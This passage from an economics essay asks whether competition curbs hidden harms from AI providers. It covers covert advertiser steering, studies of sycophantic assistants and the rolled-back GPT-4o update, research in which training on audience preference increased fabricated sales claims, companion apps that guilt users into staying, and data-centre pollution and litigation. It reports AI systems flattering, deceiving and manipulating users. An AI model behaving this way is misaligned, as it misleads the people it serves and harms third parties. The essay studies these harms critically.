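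The promise about answers is harder to enforce, because a provider can break it and still keep making it. A rough calculation can apply the reputation condition to the figures from the book experiment. It assumes that a provider earns a commission on each sponsored sale, that each user shops once a month, and that the provider values next month's money at 95% of this month's. About 12% of users suspect steering even on a search page, and the calculation also assumes that every additional user who notices steering leaves for good.

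Open persuasion would raise sponsored sales from 22.4 to 61.2 per 100 shoppers. Honesty would still be more profitable if that persuasion drove away at least 9.1% of users each month, and about 10% would leave. Concealed persuasion would raise sales less, so the threshold falls to 4.3%, but fewer than 3% of users would leave. On these assumptions, the fear of losing users is just enough to deter open persuasion, but not concealed persuasion. The assumptions are also favorable to competition, since few people will abandon a free assistant over one odd recommendation.

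The calculation leaves out the risk of a leak, which might cost a provider far more than gradual departures. A provider could reduce that risk by favoring advertisers without telling them, since 100,000 advertisers can't keep a secret. Advertisers measure how many sales their campaigns bring in, so if the assistant spoke a little more warmly of companies that advertise, they would see better results and pay more without knowing why. Only the employees who wrote the instruction or trained the model would have to keep the secret.

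A rival without advertisers can more credibly promise not to steer customers, even though they can't verify its answers either. Like the seller with equal margins in the credence-goods model, it gains nothing from bad advice. Customers can check how a company makes its money much more easily than they can audit what its assistant says. Competition can therefore reward a provider for giving up the incentive to steer, which is probably the most useful effect of competition here.

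But an assistant without visible ads may still have commercial ties. The provider may sell its own products or have business partners. Werner and colleagues say that OpenAI's agreement with the publisher Axel Springer directs users who look for news to the publisher's outlets. Sponsored content can also come from outside the company. Many assistants now use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to call other firms' tools. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of 101,363 open services that use the protocol. That supports Hanson's "rare", although the count doesn't measure how heavily people use those services.

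The ads that did exist were poorly marked. Of 6,499 ads, 9.3% carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and about two thirds of the links didn't show where they led. The assistant receives the ads as text and may drop a label when it writes its answer. The user could then follow a recommendation that neither they nor the assistant's maker recognised as paid, even if the maker had promised in good faith that no advertiser influences the assistant's answers.

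## What happens when customers prefer the answers that harm them?

In the cases so far, customers would have objected if they had known what the provider was doing, whether it was padding a bill or favouring a sponsor. But a provider can also harm customers without hiding anything. The customer reads the answer, likes it and comes back, and the harm appears later or seems to be somebody else's fault. The main example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests.

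Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister and asks two AI assistants who was right. One says he was probably unfair to her, and the other says he did nothing wrong. He will probably prefer the second answer. If the quarrel then drags on for a year, he will blame his sister, because he can't know whether an apology would have ended it.

Reputation usually protects customers because those who detect a harm leave, but when they prefer the harmful answers, competition rewards the provider that gives them. If a candid assistant keeps 90% of its users each month and a flattering one keeps 92%, then after a year the first still has 28 of every 100 users and the second has 37. The flattering provider has this advantage even though it spends no less on the service. A candid rival can explain this to customers, but it still offers answers they enjoy less.

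### How often do models take the user's side?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. The tests used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. For each of these posts, the forum's voters had decided that the writer was in the wrong.

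The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases. They endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, counting only answers that took a clear side. On the advice questions, the models endorsed what the writer had done or planned to do much more often than people, who did so 39% of the time.

The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. If so, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of the advice cases where they took a side.

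The human rate on Reddit was zero only because Cheng and colleagues chose posts where the forum had sided against the writer, so even a fair-minded judge who sometimes disagreed with the forum would look sycophantic. They found similar results with other human judges, though. The typical model took a clear side on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful actions, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all 6,560. But a neutral answer can still do harm, because people often read it as approval.

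The models in the study are also old. Providers have released several generations since GPT-4o and Llama 3, so these rates may not describe the assistants people use in late 2026.

### What does agreement do to people?

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit voters had blamed in a conflict, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set up either to approve or to criticise.

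After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the approving model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

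Participants nevertheless rated the approving answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving model more and said they were about 13% more likely to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair", although its answers had only supported their side. People trusted a reply less when told that it came from an AI system rather than a person, but the reply influenced them just as much.

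The experiments compared approving answers with disapproving ones and included no balanced answers, so part of the preference may be a dislike of being criticized. Participants also had only one conversation before saying whether they would return, and real users might tire of constant praise. But the results do show that a provider can't rely on satisfaction ratings to detect this harm, because the harmful answers get higher ratings.

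The harm falls on the user and also on the person who doesn't get an apology. That person is neither buyer nor seller, so this part of the harm is an externality, and no rival assistant can win their business by being more candid.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During part of its training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

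Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It released the update because of the positive signals from users.

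The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

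Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, called it "a big story" and said that several journalists had already contacted him. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports OpenAI's first explanation, that it had overemphasized short-term feedback.

Hanson could fairly cite this episode, because OpenAI withdrew a harmful product within five days without an order from a court or regulator. But extreme flattery is easy to recognise, and people can post screenshots of it. Anthropic's routing fault later that year lasted a month, largely because users couldn't tell a fault from an ordinary bad answer.

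But the A/B test was a small market in which users compared two products, and they favoured the worse one. Users complained only after the flattery had become absurd. A milder version might have passed the same tests and stayed in place, since users would have had less to complain about. It is also hard to know how much competition contributed to the quick withdrawal, because OpenAI's account mentions feedback from users but not any loss of users.

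OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let such problems block a launch. Outsiders can check the result more easily than they can check a token count, because anyone can send the same dilemmas to several models and compare the answers, using a method published by Cheng and colleagues. But the audit would still give a provider little reason to improve if most customers preferred the model that did worse on it.

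### Training a model to win

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train models directly on an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, or social media posts about news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 customers, voters or readers, who chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of this audience preferred. In the variant shown in the table, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the results for deception, defined as misleading claims in the sales pitches and, in the other two tasks, figures that didn't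 appear in the source.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Deception before training | Deception after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

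Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, where the share of posts containing it rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The increase is real, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check.

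The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the numbers come from different training methods. Its election figures come from different models as well. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 57%, from about 9 to 15 in 1,024, while its sales hardly changed, so in that case the added deception can't have been necessary for higher sales.

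The results also depend on the audience. The simulated customers had short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with details such as age and income, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased. Invented figures in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

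Real people also preferred the trained model's product descriptions, choosing Llama's trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), very close to the simulated result. This shows that the pitches had become more persuasive, but the participants never received the product, so they couldn't find out that the case wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications. The experiment is therefore a fair model of markets where customers never learn the truth, but it is probably too pessimistic about markets where they discover it when the product arrives.

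### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, chat briefly and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each app.

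Five of the apps replied with guilt, pressure or some other manipulation in 37.4% of cases. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never did. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes more than profit. The audit can't show whether the other companies designed these replies. Users created some of the characters on these apps, and clinginess could be part of the role.

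De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. People stayed for another 16 seconds on average after an ordinary goodbye, but for 98 seconds when the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went. Curiosity, not enjoyment, explained the effect. In a sample of people who kept writing after the various manipulative replies, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measured only time spent would count all of them as engaged customers.

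In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye and 74 after the companion described grabbing the user's arm and said "No, you're not going." After the promise of one more thing, it was 43, no worse than after the neutral reply. If real users behave like this, competition will discourage the crude tactics but not the most effective one. However, an extra 80 seconds is a small loss, and people who read a single exchange may not react like those who encounter the same tactic every night.

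### Don't customers know what is good for them?

An economist might object that this is condescending. People have good reasons to want comfort after an argument, and they often call a friend they know will take their side. Reddit's voters have heard only one account of the conflict, and their verdict doesn't settle who was right. Some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in the preprint of their study that they aren't trying to define how a model should ideally behave.

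This objection is right about customers who know what they are getting. It is weaker for the participants who described the flattering model as objective, because they thought they had received an impartial opinion. People don't usually mistake a friend's support for one. The objection also doesn't cover harm to people other than the customer, such as the sister who is waiting for an apology.

One test would be to tell people afterwards that the model would have approved of almost anything they had done, and ask whether they still preferred it. Those who did would have a good claim to know their own interests. A provider could also let users choose how blunt the assistant is, and competition should work reasonably well for people who know that they want criticism. It should also work where users soon discover that the praise was wrong. A programmer whose assistant praises broken code will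 find out when the code fails to run, but someone who gets flattering advice about their marriage has no such test.

### Products that users wish didn't exist

Customers sometimes say they would be better off without a product they choose to use. Suppose a student would demand $50 to leave a social network while all her friends stayed on it, because she would miss out. She might still pay $20 for everyone, including her, to be off it. She would then be $20 better off if the network closed, but economists who asked only how much she would demand to leave would conclude that it was worth $50 to her. Most of that $50 would compensate her for being left out, which can happen only because the network exists.

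*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in experiments with college students whose answers had real financial consequences. TikTok and Instagram made the students better off by the standard measure, but worse off once the researchers counted the losses the platforms impose on non-users. The paper's 2023 version reported that large shares of active users would have preferred each platform not to exist.

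Nobody has deceived these users, and the objection that people know their own interests supports their own judgement. But none of them can escape the harm by switching, because a rival network could treat its users better and still leave everyone who stayed off it feeling excluded. The harm is diffuse because each person who joins makes staying away only slightly worse for everyone else.

Bursztyn and colleagues studied social media, but most people use AI assistants alone. The closest parallel is probably an AI tool that people use to keep up with each other. If all the other job applicants use AI to polish their cover letters, an applicant who doesn't will look careless, though employers may learn less from the letters than before. Each applicant would still rationally pay for the best writing assistant available, and providers would compete to sell it.

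## Who bears the air pollution from AI data centres, and does anyone's choice reduce it?

Many of the power plants that supply AI data centres release fine particles and nitrogen oxides. People who breathe more of this pollution have more asthma symptoms and heart attacks, and some die early. Most of the harm falls on people other than the AI providers and their customers, and it would continue even if every customer knew about it.

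### How large is the harm?

*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) estimated the health costs of American data centres in four steps.

1. Work out what share of each region's electricity the data centres use.
2. Assign them that share of the pollution from the region's power plants, and add an allowance for the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts.
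3. Use a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to estimate how far the pollution spreads and how much illness and death it causes in each county.
4. Put a dollar value on each illness and death, and add them up.

| Year | Premature deaths | Health cost | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 433 | $6.7 billion | $47 |
| 2028, slow growth | 705 | $11.7 billion | $79 |
| 2028, fast growth | 1,262 | $20.9 billion | $142 |

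The national harm from data centres' air pollution is modest. In 2023 it was about 1.3% of the harm from all the fuel Americans burned in power plants, factories and buildings. But in the worst-affected county the cost per household was roughly $330, about seven times the average. Several of the most affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help power data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

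These figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that store photos or stream films, so AI accounts for only part of them. They are also rough, with estimated deaths in 2023 ranging from 320 to 546. The EPA's model uses emissions projections that reflect the regulations of May 2018. Giving data centres an average share of the region's pollution could understate their effect if their demand keeps an old coal plant open.

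### Would informed customers choose cleaner AI?

The 2023 estimates work out at about 3.8 cents of health damage per kilowatt-hour, compared with the 8.6 cents that the data centres paid for the electricity. If a heavy user's requests take 100 kilowatt-hours a year, they do $3.80 of damage, spread over about 140 million households. The user gets all of the benefit from the answers, but the user's own household bears only about three millionths of a cent of the damage.

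This customer may know what the provider is doing and be free to leave, but has no selfish reason to switch, so a rival with cleaner power would lose the sale if it charged even one cent more. Some people will pay extra for the sake of others, as they do for fair-trade coffee, and a label might help them find cleaner providers. But each of them pays the whole premium for a tiny reduction in total pollution, so it's tempting to leave it to others.

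Competition helps in one way. Providers pay for electricity, so they have good reason to use less of it per answer, which also reduces pollution, but they have no reason to count the other 3.8 cents.

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing activities that harm outsiders. Ideally, the tax equals the harm. For data centres, it would average 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour and raise their electricity bills by 44%. It would be higher where the power is dirtier or more people live downwind. Customers wouldn't need to know or care about the pollution, because the price would already include the cost of the harm.

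Han and colleagues ran a simulation that shows roughly how a company might respond to Pigou's tax. They moved computing work between one technology company's 13 American data centre locations, letting each site use up to 1.5 times its normal electricity. When they minimised only the electricity bill, the bill was $715 million and the health cost was $416 million. When they minimised the sum of the two, as a company paying the tax would, the bill rose by $19 million and the health cost fell by $124 million.

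Real data centres may not be able to move work so freely, and Han and colleagues call the results illustrative. But the simulation shows why competition alone doesn't produce this outcome. A company that voluntarily moved its work would spend $19 million on a benefit to other people, and a rival that didn't could charge less.

### Why don't the losers bargain or sue?

Ronald Coase, another British economist, pointed out in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that a tax isn't always necessary. Suppose a company could install a $1 million filter that would spare its neighbours $3 million of harm. If the company has a right to pollute, the neighbours can pay for the filter and still be $2 million better off. If they have a right to clean air, the company will install it rather than pay them $3 million. The company installs the filter either way, as long as the law is clear about who has which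 right and bargaining costs little.

A polluter could plausibly bargain with one neighbour. But the people harmed by a power plant's pollution may live in several states and not know they are harmed. If 20 million people had a stake, and it cost $10 to reach each one and get their agreement, the bargaining would cost $200 million, on top of the cost of any filter.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the people harmed by the pollution don't pool their money. Cleaner air benefits everyone, including those who didn't contribute, so each person does best if the others pay. The company on the other side doesn't have this problem, because it is a single party with a great deal at stake.

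Suppose a lawsuit costs $1 million. One of the worst-affected households, losing $330 a year, would never bring it alone, and the average household, which loses $47, has even less reason to. Together, 20,000 of the worst-affected households lose $6.6 million a year and could pay for the case with $50 each. But they would have to find each other, and each would be tempted to keep its $50 and let the others pay.

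People harmed by this pollution may have nobody to sue. About 92% of the estimated damage in 2023 came from power plants on the grid, which still pollute when they stay within their permits. A family also cannot show that a particular data centre caused a relative's death, because the estimates apply only to whole populations.

### The turbines at Southaven

A case near Memphis, Tennessee, avoids some of these difficulties because the pollution comes from one company at one site and may be illegal. In July 2025, xAI (now SpaceXAI) told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to run gas turbines in Southaven, just south of the Tennessee border. The turbines would power Colossus 2, a data centre about a mile away that runs the company's chatbot, Grok.

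Four days later, the regulator replied in two paragraphs that the turbines needed no permit, because each would stay on a trailer and leave within 12 months. According to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the site had 18 turbines by the end of August and 33 by the following April. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) puts the later total at 69.

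The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued on April 14, 2026, under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens enforce the law. It asks the court to impose penalties and to stop the turbines until xAI gets permits and installs proper pollution controls. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) describes members who live nearby, including a nurse less than a mile away who wears earplugs at night because of the noise.

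The choice of plaintiff fits Olson's theory quite well. He argued that large groups mostly act through organisations that already exist for other reasons. The NAACP dates from 1909 and had more than 12,000 members in Mississippi before the turbines arrived. Two non-profit law groups represent it. If it won, its members would get cleaner air but none of the penalties, which go only to the US Treasury, as the Department of Justice points out in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026).

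xAI's main defence, as Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* describes it, is that trailer-mounted turbines are temporary mobile units, which don't need the permits that a power plant does. The company can also fairly say that it asked the regulator first and got a written answer. The NAACP replies that a state can't waive federal requirements. It adds that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds, and that the company laid concrete pads to support them.

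In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the data center supports military operations and that only the executive branch can decide whether to enforce federal law. Judge Debra Brown denied that request on October 19 and xAI's own request to dismiss on October 30. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she rejected all three of the company's arguments: that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional.

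The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether xAI broke the law. The NAACP had asked in May for an injunction to stop the turbines during the case, and Brown hadn't yet ruled on that request. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that the federal government asked on November 30 for permission to appeal against the first refusal.

### How much do the turbines actually emit?

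The emissions figures in lawsuits and permits are usually the most that equipment could emit, which can be far more than it does emit. The gap is especially large for data centres' backup generators, which mostly run for only a few hours of testing. In 2023, those in Virginia emitted about 7% of what their permits allowed. Han and colleagues assume 10%, and estimate that pollution from Virginia's generators has a health cost of $220 million to $300 million a year. If the generators emitted as much as their permits allow, the cost would be ten times as high.

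The gap is smaller at Southaven, where the turbines are a main source of power. The NAACP said in its brief that 33 turbines could emit about 2,500 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and its later figure was more than 5,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. In a November preprint, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated actual emissions from the turbine models and how much each ran. They found that the fleet emitted at a rate of about 2,100 US tons a year between April and July 2026, about five times the limit for the permanent power plant that the company is building on the same site.

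The company doesn't report hourly emissions, so Qiang and colleagues used satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide. They took the readings within 5 km of the turbines, subtracted those from similar land 10 to 20 km away, and compared the result with the same days and hours in the two previous years. Nitrogen dioxide had risen by about half. None of the 655 other urban locations they examined had such an unusual increase in any year since 2020.

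Other evidence suggests that the turbines caused the increase in pollution. The increase grew as the company added more turbines, and it extended downwind of them. To cause it, two ordinary power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did.

About 116,000 people live where the increase was largest. Two thirds live in Tennessee, and about three quarters are Black. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor with recent data is about 25 km away, and the satellites detected no increase at that site, so the official network would have missed the pollution.

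Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, at a cost of $49 million in 2019 dollars. The estimate comes from a model, and it nearly doubles under a different assumption about how deadly the particles are. Only half of the deaths occur within about 150 km of the site, because the gases take hours to turn into harmful particles. The neighbours can hear the turbines and are in the best position to sue, but most of the people who die live well beyond the visible plume.

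Across all the pollutants in the study's main model, the turbines did about as much damage per unit of electricity as power from the grid, much of whose harm comes from coal. If xAI had waited and bought the same electricity from the grid, it might have done similar harm to different people. But it could have done much less harm by using selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on all its turbines instead of only some. SCR turns most of the nitrogen oxides in exhaust into nitrogen and water. The turbines without SCR produced 78% of the electricity and 98% of the nitrogen oxides, and fitting it to all of them would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths.

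### Would the penalty change xAI's decision?

The complaint cites a maximum penalty of $124,426 per day of violation, or about $45 million for a year. As with DuPont's pollution of drinking water, the penalty has to be compared with what the company gains by not waiting.

Nobody outside xAI knows exactly what the early start was worth, but keeping a small fraction of the planned chips from standing idle for a year would be enough to offset a $45 million penalty. If money tied up in idle computers costs their owner 10% a year, the penalty is offset by keeping about $450 million of computers from standing idle for that long. At an assumed $40,000 per installed chip, that is about 11,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports plans for about 860,000 chips.

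This probably understates the gain, because AI chips lose value quickly and the company could also lose customers by starting late. But the penalty would be several times larger if the court counted several violations a day. An injunction would matter more than either, because the company would lose the use of whatever computers the turbines power.

The maximum penalty happens to be close to the estimated yearly damage, so it is roughly what Pigou would have charged, and his tax probably wouldn't have stopped the turbines either. An economist could reasonably accept this if the computing is worth more than the harm, although the people downwind still get no compensation. A tax should make the company use SCR wherever that is cheaper than the harm it prevents. A flat daily penalty gives the company no reason to do this, because the penalty is the same however much each turbine emits.

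Even a proper tax might fail if it applied only at Southaven. Qiang and colleagues calculate that SCR on a new turbine prevents damage worth about 1.5 times its cost over 30 years, but only about 0.18 times its cost in one year. The turbine can later move to another site and pollute there. Coase's bargain has the same problem, because the turbine's future neighbours don't yet know that they should take part.

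### Does the race for power make pollution worse?

Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so a company that brings its own generators can start sooner. Qiang and colleagues cite the research group Global Energy Monitor, which found that proposed gas capacity meant to power American data centres directly had nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. Almost half of the proposed equipment would emit more per unit of electricity than the most efficient gas plants. Developers may never build many of these projects.

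The order in which turbines arrived at Southaven suggests that adding them quickly led to weaker pollution control. Seven of the first eight had SCR, but only 14 in the whole fleet did. SCR takes time to install. In January 2026, according to the NAACP, installation was still incomplete on turbines that the company's consultant had expected on site by mid-December. The type of turbine may also have mattered, since the larger models had no SCR.

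A monopolist would also ignore the harm from its air pollution, but it could wait for a grid connection without losing customers to a rival. Askell and colleagues described a similar incentive in the race to cut safety testing, except that customers do gain when a provider doesn't wait for the grid, because they get more computing sooner.

xAI isn't the only company facing such complaints. Environmental groups have sued the developers of two data centres in San Antonio, who also argue that citizen suits are unconstitutional, according to Mehta (2026), in *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits*. In December, the NAACP's president said it was considering suits against at least three more companies, as REVOLT's *NAACP considers suing AI companies over environmental harm to Black communities* reports.

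### What have regulators tightened or relaxed?

Some regulators have required SCR directly. The NAACP said xAI was running up to 35 turbines without permits at Colossus 1, the company's first Memphis data centre. xAI later removed 20 and obtained a permit for the other 15. That permit requires SCR. Mississippi's permit for the permanent plant at Southaven, issued in March 2026, requires both SCR and continuous monitoring.

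The rules for temporary turbines are looser. Federal standards published in January 2026 let eligible turbines that stay no more than 24 months emit nitrogen oxides at up to 25 parts per million, compared with a limit of 2 for the permanent plant. The EPA's economic analysis of these standards put no dollar value on the health benefits of cutting nitrogen oxides. The agency has also clarified that data centres may run backup generators for up to 50 hours a year outside emergencies, under certain conditions, to support the grid.

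In July 2026, Mississippi barred xAI from adding more temporary turbines and set deadlines for removing the existing ones, but it didn't require selective catalytic reduction (SCR) or limit the fleet's total emissions. The state later extended some of the deadlines by five months. Under the current schedule, xAI must remove the turbines with SCR at the end of 2026 but may keep most of the others until dates between March and July 2027. The average emission rate of the remaining fleet would therefore rise by about 16% in January 2027.

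The state regulator has been stricter about water than about the turbines. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that the regulator is seeking the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day from the same company for building without water permits. On the turbines, the regulator says the October ruling doesn't bind it because it isn't a party to the case.

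Mississippi also has little to gain from stricter air rules. About 18% of the estimated deaths from the turbines occur there, 35% in Tennessee and the rest in other states. Even over 30 years, SCR on a new turbine would bring Mississippi's residents benefits worth less than a third of its cost, so a regulator that perfectly served only those residents would not require it.

Federal law lets downwind states object to pollution from their neighbours, but recent petitions from Delaware and Maryland took about two years to decide, and a temporary turbine can be gone by then. Qiang and colleagues propose emission standards that apply to a turbine wherever it operates, which would give its owner a reason to fit SCR before first renting it out. A proposed federal rule for mobile turbines, which entered White House review in October 2026, could set such standards.

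## Can liability, disclosure and audits reach harms that customers miss?

People who live near the Southaven turbines can hear them, and the NAACP was ready to sue. Customers whose AI bills are slightly padded have no such obvious sign of harm and no organisation ready to sue for them. Courts and governments can help these customers in several ways, each of which mainly repairs one of the four conditions. Disclosure and certificates help customers notice poor quality, and audits help trace it to the provider. Class actions let people sue over losses too small to pursue alone. Larger damages make the provider lose more from the harm than it gained.

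No single repair is enough, since a right to sue is worth nothing to a customer who doesn't know that anything happened.

### When does liability work?

Under liability, a firm pays for harm after it happens and decides for itself how to prevent it, while regulation sets requirements in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations that determine which works better. Liability works better when firms know more about their risks than a regulator does. It works badly when the firm couldn't pay for all the harm, or when the victims might never sue. The fourth consideration is administrative cost, which is often lower under liability because courts only deal with harm that has occurred.

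AI providers know far more about their systems than any agency does, which favours liability, but customers rarely sue over harms they can't see, which favours regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) analyses this kind of conflict formally and concludes that neither tool is better in general. Using both usually works better than using one, because regulators lack information and some firms that do harm escape paying for it.

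Suppose a provider could spend $200,000 to prevent a billing fault that would cost its customers $1 million. It should do so, but if there is only a 10% chance that anyone will discover and prove the fault, the provider expects to pay $100,000 in damages and saves money by leaving the fault alone. A court can correct this by multiplying the damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the share of such harms that lead to a successful claim. If the court would award $10 million in this case, the provider expects to pay $1 million, the same as the harm, and fixes the fault.

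The multiplier has limits. A reseller with $500,000 in assets and a one-in-ten chance of being caught expects to lose at most $50,000, whatever the court awards. If nobody can detect the harm, *q* is zero and no award is large enough. Courts also know little about *q*, since they see only the harms that somebody caught. If a court mistakes an accidental software fault for cheating, a tenfold award makes the mistake ten times as expensive.

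The US Supreme Court considered almost the same calculation in *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996). Nine months after buying a new BMW, Ira Gore learned that the company had repainted it before the sale. BMW had sold 983 repainted cars as new without telling the buyers. The jury put Gore's loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages, about the total loss if every buyer had lost $4,000.

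Alabama's supreme court halved the punitive award, but the US Supreme Court still found it "grossly excessive", and the Alabama court then cut it to $50,000. Besides its size, the award was a problem because many of the sales took place in other states, where BMW's policy may have been legal. The Supreme Court said that a higher ratio of punitive to actual damages may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Punitive damages of nine times the loss, plus the loss itself, make up for a *q* of 10% but not 1%.

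Gore's lawsuit did protect later buyers, because BMW began to disclose all such repairs within days of the jury's verdict. But this depended on one customer noticing the paint, and when AI harms are hidden, there may be no customer who notices them.

### What if each loss is too small to sue over?

Suppose a provider overbills 5 million subscribers by $5 each. No subscriber would hire a lawyer to recover $5. But in a class action, one customer sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, so $25 million is at stake and lawyers will compete for the case.

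Many American companies avoid class actions by requiring customers, in their terms of service, to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued AT&T over $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. California's courts had a rule against enforcing such clauses, but the Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal arbitration law overrides that rule. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that barring customers from combining their claims can lead them to abandon small ones.

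AT&T's clause was fairly generous to customers who brought a claim. It guaranteed at least $7,500 to any customer who won more in arbitration than the company had offered to settle. That helps customers who have noticed a loss but not the rest, whom a class action would have covered without their doing anything.

OpenAI's December 2024 terms required American consumers to settle disputes by arbitration and barred class actions, although new users could opt out within 30 days. A user who suffers a hidden harm more than a year later would have had no particular reason to opt out in time.

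European law is more favourable to group claims, because a 2020 EU directive lets approved consumer organisations sue for many people at once. The EU's new Product Liability Directive should also make some claims against AI companies easier. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the company to hand over evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

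Those rules help claimants trace a harm, a step at which many claims against AI companies would otherwise fail. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it won't help someone who paid for GPT-5 and got a small open model, or who bought the worse of two investment funds on a chatbot's advice. Courts will also have to decide when bad advice makes an AI system defective, and customers must suspect something is wrong before they can go to court.

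### Can certificates create demand for better AI?

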